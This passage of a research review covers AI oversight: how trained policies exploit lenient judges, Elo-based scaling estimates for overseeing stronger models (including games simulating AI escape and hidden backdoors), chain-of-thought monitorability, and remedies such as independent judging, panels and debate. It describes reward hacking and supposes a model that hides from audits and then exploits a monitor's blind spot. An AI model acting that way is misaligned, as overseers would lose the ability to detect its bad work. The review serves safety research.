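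Changing the judge made a much larger difference. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge of the 7B policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. This fits the judge account, and so does Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a policy's size had little effect on overoptimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better judge may therefore have the same types of flaw but give a policy fewer chances to exploit them.

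The larger policies also did better by the stronger models' standards, so they weren't simply becoming worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that was clearly stronger than its judge, and it exploited the judge faster when they weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. But this also widened the gap between the policy and the judge, so either the weaker judge or the wider gap could explain the result.

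### Leniency that the policy can exploit

Mahmoud and colleagues had to measure the true quality of the answers with other models, which can also be wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute that quality exactly. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it tries to use, with 124,416 possible combinations. The policy has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it, and the program can find every smallest set of features that would settle the decision.

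The score combines precision, the share of named features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation names. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that names just those three scores 1. An explanation that names them along with five others has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, and scores

2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55

A checker that tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision gives both explanations the maximum score. A policy that is uncertain which features matter can then raise its reward by naming more features.

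The researchers degraded the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version. The exact checker also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect the training. These are some of the true scores on new rules, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Checker that supplied the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 |
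| Exact checker | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checker missing one of the access rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model reading the explanation | 0.87 |
| Checker with 15% random errors on each feature | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checker that ignores unnecessary features | 0.67, 0.64 |

With the lenient checker in the last row, the policy began naming more features, and its explanations got worse. In the first of the two runs, the checker's reported score on new rules was 0.94, but the true score was 0.67. Random errors did about as much harm, but they also lowered the reported score, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

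Scoring every answer too high did no harm by itself, because training compares answers within a group and a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. Early in training, the language model gave explanations worth 0.73 an average score of 0.88, but it ranked them nearly correctly. The harm came from scoring answers too high when they had one particular fault, which the policy could easily produce more of. For the same amount of ranking error, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

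Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the lenient checker in ten more runs, with different software and in some cases a different model. The lenient checker lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. With Phi-3.5-mini, the drop grew from 0.02 to 0.09 when the policy had more preparation before training. A policy may need a certain level of skill before it can exploit a checker's leniency. If so, a checker that was safe with one model could fail with its more capable successor.

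### Auditing both models

These results suggest that an audit should test what a monitor accepts together with what the monitored model tends to produce. A list of known bad answers tests only the monitor, so it can make a harmless flaw look urgent when the model never produces that kind of answer, or miss a mild flaw that the model often triggers.

A more informative audit would sample the model's own work on realistic tasks, use a more reliable check to find the bad cases, and count those the monitor passes. This needn't take much compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers to measure how often each pattern appeared in a starting policy's work on a set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, and its exposure below 0.19. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread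 within 300 steps. But if their timing curve holds at lower exposures, a pattern at 0.19 could still spread after about 1,500 steps, and many training runs are longer than that.

The audit also goes out of date when the model changes. In the two-pattern runs, examples making up less than 4% of a small fine-tuning set made it possible for the policy to find a flaw. Developers would therefore need to sample again after each round of fine-tuning, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

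Sampling also measures only what a model usually does. That works for training, where a policy finds a blind spot by happening to produce a kind of answer the monitor misjudges. But a model that could predict its monitor's mistakes might deliberately choose a kind of answer it otherwise almost never gives, or avoid giving it during the audit. Its measured exposure would then be close to zero until it started exploiting the blind spot.

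## How does oversight change as the capability gap widens?

Wang's experiments could not separate the effect of the capability gap from that of the judge's quality. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the gap more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models of very different ability play four games in which one side oversees the other, then used the results to estimate how well oversight would work across wider gaps.

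### Oversight as a game with ratings

Each model gets two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent that tries to get past the overseer. The two are separate because a model may be better at telling lies than at catching them. The ratings use the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

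1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 24% if the opponent leads by 200 points, and to 9.1% if it leads by 400. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates between many pairs of models.

These game ratings measure skill at one task. For general ability, the researchers used each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes. They used a line in three pieces to describe how game skill depends on general ability. Game skill is flat at first because the weakest models can't do the task at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once models have nothing left to learn about the task.

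The researchers first tested this on a version of the game Nim, which shows where the two plateaus come from. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. Each model writes a short program to choose its moves. A model that can't write a working program loses however well it understands the game. A model that has worked out the perfect strategy, which is to leave a multiple of five tokens whenever possible, can't improve further.

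On a plateau, the capability gap can widen without affecting oversight. An opponent that already plays perfectly doesn't get harder to oversee as its general capability grows. Similarly, an overseer on the lower plateau can gain a lot of general capability without catching anything more.

### Why the slopes matter more than the gap

Between the plateaus, the result depends on how fast each side's game skill rises with general ability. Suppose the overseer gains m points in the game for each point of general ability, and the opponent gains k. If the overseer's general rating is R and the opponent's is R + D, the opponent's lead in the game is

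constant + (k − m) × R + k × D

The opponent's lead depends on the capability gap, D, multiplied by k, so the gap makes no difference if k is 0. If both models improve by the same amount, D stays the same, but the opponent's lead changes by k − m for each point that both gain.

For example, suppose an overseer has a general rating of 1,200, its opponent has a rating of 1,400, and two models rated 1,200 would be evenly matched in the game. The general gap is 200 in every row below, before and after the two models improve.

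| Overseer's slope (m) | Opponent's slope (k) | Overseer's chance now | Chance after both gain 400 general points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 44% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 9% | 1% |

For the same gap, oversight can therefore get better, get worse or stay the same as AI advances. The comparison in the table also depends on where the two sides start, which the constant in the formula captures.

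In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, the overseers' skill rose faster with general ability than their opponents' did. Those three games were Mafia, Debate and Wargames, which simulates an AI trying to escape human control. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, where the overseer looks for hidden flaws in programs, the opponents' skill rose faster.

### Mafia and Debate

Mafia is a party game about finding a liar. In the researchers' version, five villagers, who act as the overseers, play against one Mafia member whose identity they don't know. Each night, the Mafia member secretly removes one player. Each day, the remaining players talk in three rounds, speaking in random order, and then vote to remove someone they suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins once only one villager is left.

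The villagers have to judge their opponent mostly by what it says, as a monitor often does. But they outnumber it five to one and can question it. The opponent, in turn, takes part in their discussion and can turn them against each other.

Luck also matters a lot in Mafia. If every vote removes a player, the villagers can vote wrongly only once and still win. Villagers who voted at random would then win about 38% of games that began with a vote and 47% of games that began with a night. The paper's claim that random players would almost never win any of the games except Debate doesn't seem right for Mafia.

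In Debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question. They speak in turn for three rounds and can see everything said so far. The overseer acts as the judge, who then reads the transcript and tries to pick the right answer. Some questions are about a long article that only the debaters can see. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets, which cover common misconceptions, yes-or-no facts, long reading passages and logical deduction.

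More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The pattern was similar across the datasets. In the formula, k was close to 0, so the results depended on the judge's own ability rather than the capability gap between judge and debaters. This agrees with Wang's evidence that a judge's quality may matter more than the gap.

The rules of Debate may explain part of this result. One of the two debaters always argues for the right answer, so a more capable model strengthens the honest side as well as the dishonest one. An ordinary monitor has no honest debater to help it check a stronger model's work.

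### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model is too weak to oversee a very strong one, developers could place models of intermediate ability between them. The trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger model, which would oversee a stronger one, and so on up to the model the developers want to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

The chain works only if every step succeeds. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let L be the final model's lead over the first overseer in the game. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is

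L − D + D / n

An opponent with the same general ability as its overseer would lead by L − D, and each step adds D / n because the opponent is that much more capable. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((L − D + D / n) / 400))]^n

The table gives the results when the final model leads the first overseer by 400 points in general capability. In the first case, it also leads by 400 points in the game. In the second, the two are level in the game.

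| Steps | Final model leads by 400: each step | Whole chain | Level in the game: each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Adding a second step lowers the chance of success in the first case and raises it in the second. In both cases, splitting the gap reduces the opponent's lead by 200 points at each step, but the overseers have to win twice. Two steps are better than one only if each step's chance of success exceeds the square root of the single step's chance. That threshold is 30% in the first case, where each step reaches only 24%, and 71% in the second, where each step reaches 76%.

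The two cases differ in how well an overseer does against an opponent of its own general ability. In the first case, L − D is 0, so the overseer and its opponent would be evenly matched. Even the smallest step would succeed only about half the time, and so would each step in a long chain. In the second case, the overseer would have a lead of 400 points and win 91% of the time. Chaining replaces one uneven contest with several between models of nearly equal general ability, which helps only if the game itself favours the overseer. With a general gap of 400 points, two steps beat one as long as the final model's lead in the game is below about 226 points.

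How many steps are best depends on the same advantage. If the final model's lead in the game is at least as large as the general gap, a single step is best. If the overseers have an overwhelming advantage, the best number approaches

D × ln(10) / 400

which is 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. Beyond that number, further steps add more chances to fail than they take away.

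Under the formula, if the general gap doubles to 800 points while the final model's lead in the game stays at 400, the best chain has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time, up from 9.1% for the best option at the original gap. The same lead is spread over a wider range of general ability, so models near the overseer's level are weaker at the game. In practice, a more capable model would usually have a larger lead in the game too, so this result doesn't mean that developers would gain from a wider gap.

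### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the slopes they measured in the four games. These are their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates are low even in Mafia and Wargames, where the overseers' skill rose faster than their opponents', and they fall further as the overseen model gets stronger. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other estimates but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

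Developers would also have to repeat the whole process for later models. If each round succeeds with probability s and any failure is permanent, the number of rounds before the chance of having avoided failure drops to one half is

ln(0.5) / ln(s)

The chain in the worked example succeeds 57.7% of the time, so the chance that every round has succeeded falls to 50% after about 1.3 rounds. With a 99% success rate per round, that takes about 69 rounds. A success rate that would be high for any of these games could therefore still be too low for a process that developers rely on for years.

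### How far to trust these estimates

The estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the data. The 14 models in the study had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1,103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1,377 (a version of GPT-4o), so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range, which a good fit to 14 models doesn't guarantee. They also assume that neither side reaches a plateau, although the study's model includes plateaus.

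The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the models are now far behind the best available. None was built to reason at length before answering. Newer models may have different slopes, and the slopes largely determine the result. The researchers also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability, because people's votes partly reflect style and willingness to comply.

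A deeper problem for studying blind spots is that Elo puts all the players of a game on a single scale of skill. For example, one overseer might be good at spotting invented facts and another at spotting faulty reasoning, while one opponent invents facts and another reasons badly. If each overseer wins 90% of the time against the opponent whose errors it spots well and 10% of the time against the other, the best Elo fit gives all four models the same rating. It then predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time.

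Elo ratings can't represent this kind of mismatch, which is what a strong model would look for. The win rate is also an average over many questions or programs, so it can hide a blind spot, as a monitor's average error rate can.

The games are simple, and the opponents tried to deceive only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues note that training models to act against their overseers would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with the proprietary models in their study. A model trained against a particular overseer would probably be harder to oversee than one that was only instructed to deceive.

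The chained estimates depend on two more assumptions, because the researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest. The first is that the steps are independent. Two independent steps that each succeed 76% of the time both succeed 58% of the time, but if they always succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 76% of the time. A small fault that the first overseer misses could also make the next overseer worse at its job, which would lower the chain's success rate. The second assumption is that a model that has passed one check is fit to carry out the next. A model isn't trustworthy just because it lost a game of Mafia, so developers would need other grounds for using it as a trusted monitor.

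### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the study yet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it as complementary work and proposes a way to make agents act more cautiously during deployment, but doesn't test the Elo model.

Some later results test parts of the model. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studied eight models that had learned to exploit loopholes in their training on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the models' written reasoning to detect the cheating. The researchers scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cheating that the monitor catches.

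Larger monitors did better in every comparison, and more capable models were harder to catch, so both sides' skill rose with ability, as the Elo model assumes. However, the 72B monitor was not much better than the 14B one. This could be the start of an upper plateau, although three monitors from one family are too few to tell. If it is, larger monitors would not keep up with models that continue to improve. The researchers think stronger models are harder to catch because they write better reasoning, which would fit the earlier finding that stronger models' mistakes look more like correct work.

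Research on red-teaming, in which one model looks for failures in another's safeguards, gives some support to the shape of the Elo curve. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that success across more than 600 pairs of models followed the capability gap along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like the one in the Elo formula.

A more capable model may also give its monitor less evidence. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make reading it less useful: solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves the monitor nothing to read, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before any further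 training were also better at reasoning without writing it out, as were models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over written reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. Released models already show a sign of this. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra against monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

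The Elo model assumes that the rules of each game stay fixed as the players improve. If stronger models also reveal less of their reasoning, monitoring them would be harder than slopes measured on older models would suggest. A monitor that reads actions as well as reasoning would be less affected, because a model must act to do harm, even if it never writes down its plans.

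## What helps a weaker monitor judge a stronger model?

A weaker monitor may approve a stronger model's bad work because the work looks right and the monitor has no other evidence. A remedy therefore has to supply information that doesn't depend on how the work looks. The monitor can work out its own answer, compare its verdict with those of other monitors, or read a critic's objections. Most of these remedies don't require developers to train the monitor, unlike prover-verifier games and observers that share a model's weights.

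### Committing to an answer first

Zhou tested several remedies on wrong answers from the self-play experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had learned to produce mistakes that its own judge accepted. When told to solve each problem itself and to reject answers when in doubt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's solution throughout, and its own answer was right 97% of the time.

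So the judge could solve these problems, but usually didn't use that ability when it was given a fluent solution to approve. Zhou calls this anchoring. Hiding the policy's solution worked about as well. On all 1,319 test questions, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than independence. Judges that scored a visible answer could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the blind judge in a later experiment with a Gemma policy could write up to 2,048 with its reasoning mode on.

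### Why the judge's own error rate sets a limit

Suppose the policy's answer is wrong. A judge that has committed to its own answer accepts only if the two answers match, so its own answer must be wrong too. This gives Zhou's bound:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on those problems

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate was lower because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy. If c is the share of the judge's mistakes that match the policy's, then

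false acceptance rate = (1 − the judge's accuracy) × c

A rate of 1.2% implies that c was about one sixth. The value of c would probably be higher on multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. On the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. If c were 0.6, the same judge would accept 4.2% of wrong answers.

The bound also helps detect anchoring. A judge with 93% accuracy that solved each problem independently could not accept 71.9% of wrong answers, so telling the judge to solve the problem itself did not make its answers independent.

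Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the reward in training. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy found no blind spot to exploit. The policy's accuracy barely changed, but training this short hadn't raised it much even when the rewards were perfect.

### When the judge can't solve the task

A judge that commits to its own answer also rejects right answers whenever its answer is wrong. If the judge is as accurate on problems the policy gets wrong as on those the policy gets right, how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones both depend on how good it is at the task.

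| Judge's own accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7% | 7% |
| 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments solved about 67% of its problems. Such a judge might accept few wrong answers, because its mistakes would often differ from the policy's, but it would reject about a third of the right ones. This is a serious problem for weak-to-strong oversight, because developers want a stronger model mainly for tasks that the weaker one can't do.

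The bound also requires answers to match exactly, which programs rarely do. In Zhou's programming experiment, the judge sketched its own algorithm before scoring the programs. Among the programs that an 8-billion-parameter judge scored highest, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 0.378 to 0.227. The gap was about the same for a 14-billion-parameter judge, at 0.225. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

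A judge that only compares final answers also can't tell how a model reached them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions that get the right answer but avoid the reasoning the problem was meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly narrowing a range instead of deriving it. Judges that looked for these shortcuts tended to miss them on problems beyond their own ability.

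There is often no single right answer to check an agent's action against, either. Before reading the agent's command, a monitor could instead list the actions that the user's request permits. Zhou did not test this, but suggests future judges could commit in advance to a list of criteria or to tests that a program can run.

### Why judges on a panel fail together

Judges that all rely on how plausible an answer looks will tend to accept the same wrong answers, so a panel of them is not the easy remedy it would be if their mistakes were independent.

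Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) the chances that three judges accept it. Zhou assumes that all three chances rise with s and that the judges otherwise decide independently. Then, averaging over the policy's wrong answers,

average of (q₁ × q₂ × q₃) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

The left side is how often all three judges accept a wrong answer, and the right side is how often they would if their verdicts were independent. The left side is usually larger because a wrong answer that one judge accepts is probably plausible, so the others are more likely to accept it too.

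For example, suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible. Each judge accepts 90% of these plausible wrong answers, 10% of the other wrong answers and 90% of the right answers. A single judge therefore accepts half of all wrong answers. The table shows what happens if a panel accepts an answer only when every judge does.

| Number of judges | Wrong answers accepted if errors are independent | Wrong answers accepted if judges share a sense of plausibility | Right answers accepted |
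|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 24% | 48% |

If training makes all the policy's wrong answers look plausible, three judges accept 73% of both the wrong answers and the right ones. Adding judges then lowers both rates equally, so a panel of any size accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Majority voting has the same weakness, and Zhou proved that so does every rule under which an additional vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

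Zhou's own panel consisted of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-12B, and all three had to accept.

| | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges with the same individual rates | 24% | 47% |
| The actual panel | 44% | 55% |
| Its strictest member alone | 48% | 57% |

After self-play in the mildest of three runs, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. The average over all three runs rose from 44% to 65%. The panel was hardly better than its strictest member at rejecting wrong answers, and in the mildest run it also rejected 36% of the right ones.

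Using the panel as the reward in training raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%, so the policy had apparently learned what persuades judges in general.

Real judges only partly agree on what looks plausible, so a panel can still help when nobody is training against it. On ordinary wrong programs, the best of three judges accepted 25.7%, while the whole panel accepted 16.4%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times what would be expected if the judges were independent.

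Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of 300 solutions, mostly the same ones. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, but in a majority vote it could change the result only on the few solutions where the other two disagreed. High agreement can mean that both judges are right, so the overlap doesn't prove that they share a blind spot.

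Better ways of combining judges' scores offer little protection against a blind spot that most of the judges share. *RoPoLL*, for example, describes a method of averaging that stays accurate even if up to half of the judges give arbitrary or adversarial scores, but it relies on the remaining judges being sound.

### A critic whose claims the judge can check

A critic can give a judge evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail, which is more useful than another verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In some runs, another copy of the model critiqued the answer and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

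The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with and without the critic, using the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answers themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
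|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 59% | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

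The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because these two problems always occurred together, the five pairings can't show which matters more. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

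In those three, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false alarms barely changed. The critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit, because removing the later exchanges left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

The puzzle results are encouraging because the judges could solve few of the puzzles themselves. If Gemini 3 Flash had to commit to its own answer first, it would reject most correct answers. But it can check a critic's claim that a proposed rule doesn't fit one of the examples, which is much easier than finding the rule.

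The three judges scored within about three points of the critic, so they depended heavily on its ability. They also depended on its honesty. The critic was a copy of the model whose work it was checking, and nobody had asked it to mislead the judge. If a model were working against its users, its copy might not mention the flaw that mattered.

### Human and AI judges of a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies defended opposite statements about a topic in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and one of the statements was always false. Judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

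In the debate group, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, which questioned a single model arguing for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, and guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, so the 16-point rise is weaker evidence for debate than it seems.

Most AI judges did not improve significantly. Without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The much weaker Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the larger models already got most of the facts right, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold false beliefs, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10, but the other three large models did not change significantly.

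These results may differ from those of Elasky and colleagues because the judges could check different things. A judge can test a claim about a program by working through an example, but it can't confirm a claim about aviation history from the debate alone. It has to rely on what it already knows or on which side sounds more convincing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises the flaw.

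Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges vote on or discuss the debates. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their minds during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up right answers more often (26%) than they corrected wrong ones (18%).

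Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the different models may not explain all of the benefit. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. They suggest that diverse juries could reduce this risk, but that adding judges with the same bias would not.

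### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training to keep a policy from exploiting a weaker judge. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. If a solution earned a reward of r from the judge's votes, the critic earned 1 − r.

Debate raised the policy's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the policy trained on correct answers:

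(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued, so developers would not need to know when to stop.

But the critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every exchange by writing very long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect, because it received more reward for objecting.

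When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the policy reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The reply did not improve the normal judge's accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic using correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's ability to use a good critique may therefore limit debate as much as the critic's knowledge does.

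Debate may also work mainly by making a judge harder to exploit rather than by helping it find the truth. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tested this with a judge that classified images. With a fixed judge, more capable agents lowered its accuracy when they worked alone but not when they debated. However, combining the judge's own verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image did almost as well as debate. When the judge was trained too, debate was about as effective as a single agent.

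### Letting the stronger models settle a disagreement

A weak judge may not need to decide between two stronger models if they can reach agreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models that gave different answers to graduate-level questions and had them identify exactly where they disagreed. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five rounds. A weak judge read the discussion and chose an answer. On its own, the judge solved only 11–26% of the questions.

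| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

The method in the last row needs only a record of which model usually does better, with no discussion or judge. The result also depended on which models were paired. Disagreement resolution beat the better model in the pair for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% against 64.9%), but not for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%).

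The test included only questions on which exactly one of the models was right at first. In ordinary use, both models could be wrong, or they could share a mistake and never disagree. When the models reached agreement, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no check of its own. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and acknowledge that their method would be vulnerable otherwise.

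### Giving the weaker model the critic's job

Jin and colleagues had a weak model criticise a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The weak model only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition, without solving the problem or giving a verdict.

On an instruction-following test, Phi-4-14B's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% after critiques from a model about a quarter of its size. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With thinking models, accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is two more problems solved.

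Some of this gain may come from giving the strong model a second try. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, but they did test bad critiques, using, where available, ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without revision, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with the usual ones. On the science questions, though, the bad critiques removed the whole gain.

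Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to give the improved answers without needing a critique. To avoid training on misleading critiques, they kept only the critiques that led to a correct revised answer, which again requires knowing the correct answers. This training may improve an honest model's work, but it doesn't give a monitor a new way to recognise bad work, and a deceptive model could ignore the critique.

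### What each remedy costs and assumes

| Remedy | What the judge gains | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing first | Its own answer | Right answers rejected when the judge can't solve the problem | The judge can usually solve the task, and answers can be matched |
| Panel that must agree | Other judges' verdicts | More computing and more false alarms | The judges have different blind spots |
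| One critique | A specific claim to check | Another use of the strong model | The critic is honest and better than the judge, and the judge checks its claims |
| Debate training | Objections throughout training | Slower and more complicated training | The critic doesn't learn to exploit the judge |
| Disagreement resolution | An agreed answer | Up to five rounds with two strong models | Both models are honest, and at least one is right |
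| Weak critic | No new evidence for its verdict | A second answer from the strong model | The strong model makes good use of criticism |

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the model learned at a quarter of the usual rate, and only about half of each training batch went to solving problems. Giving the judge a single critique when it reaches its verdict takes much less compute. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky's team, recommends first checking whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's claims. This check requires a sample of tasks with known answers, and developers would need to repeat it when they replace either model.

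A developer can use the same sample to measure how often the judge solves the tasks itself. If it nearly always does, having it commit to an answer first is the most effective of these remedies and doesn't require trusting the stronger model. If it rarely does, a critique with claims the judge can check is more promising. If it sometimes does, the developer could use a critic only when the judge's own answer differs from the policy's, though none of these studies tested that combination.
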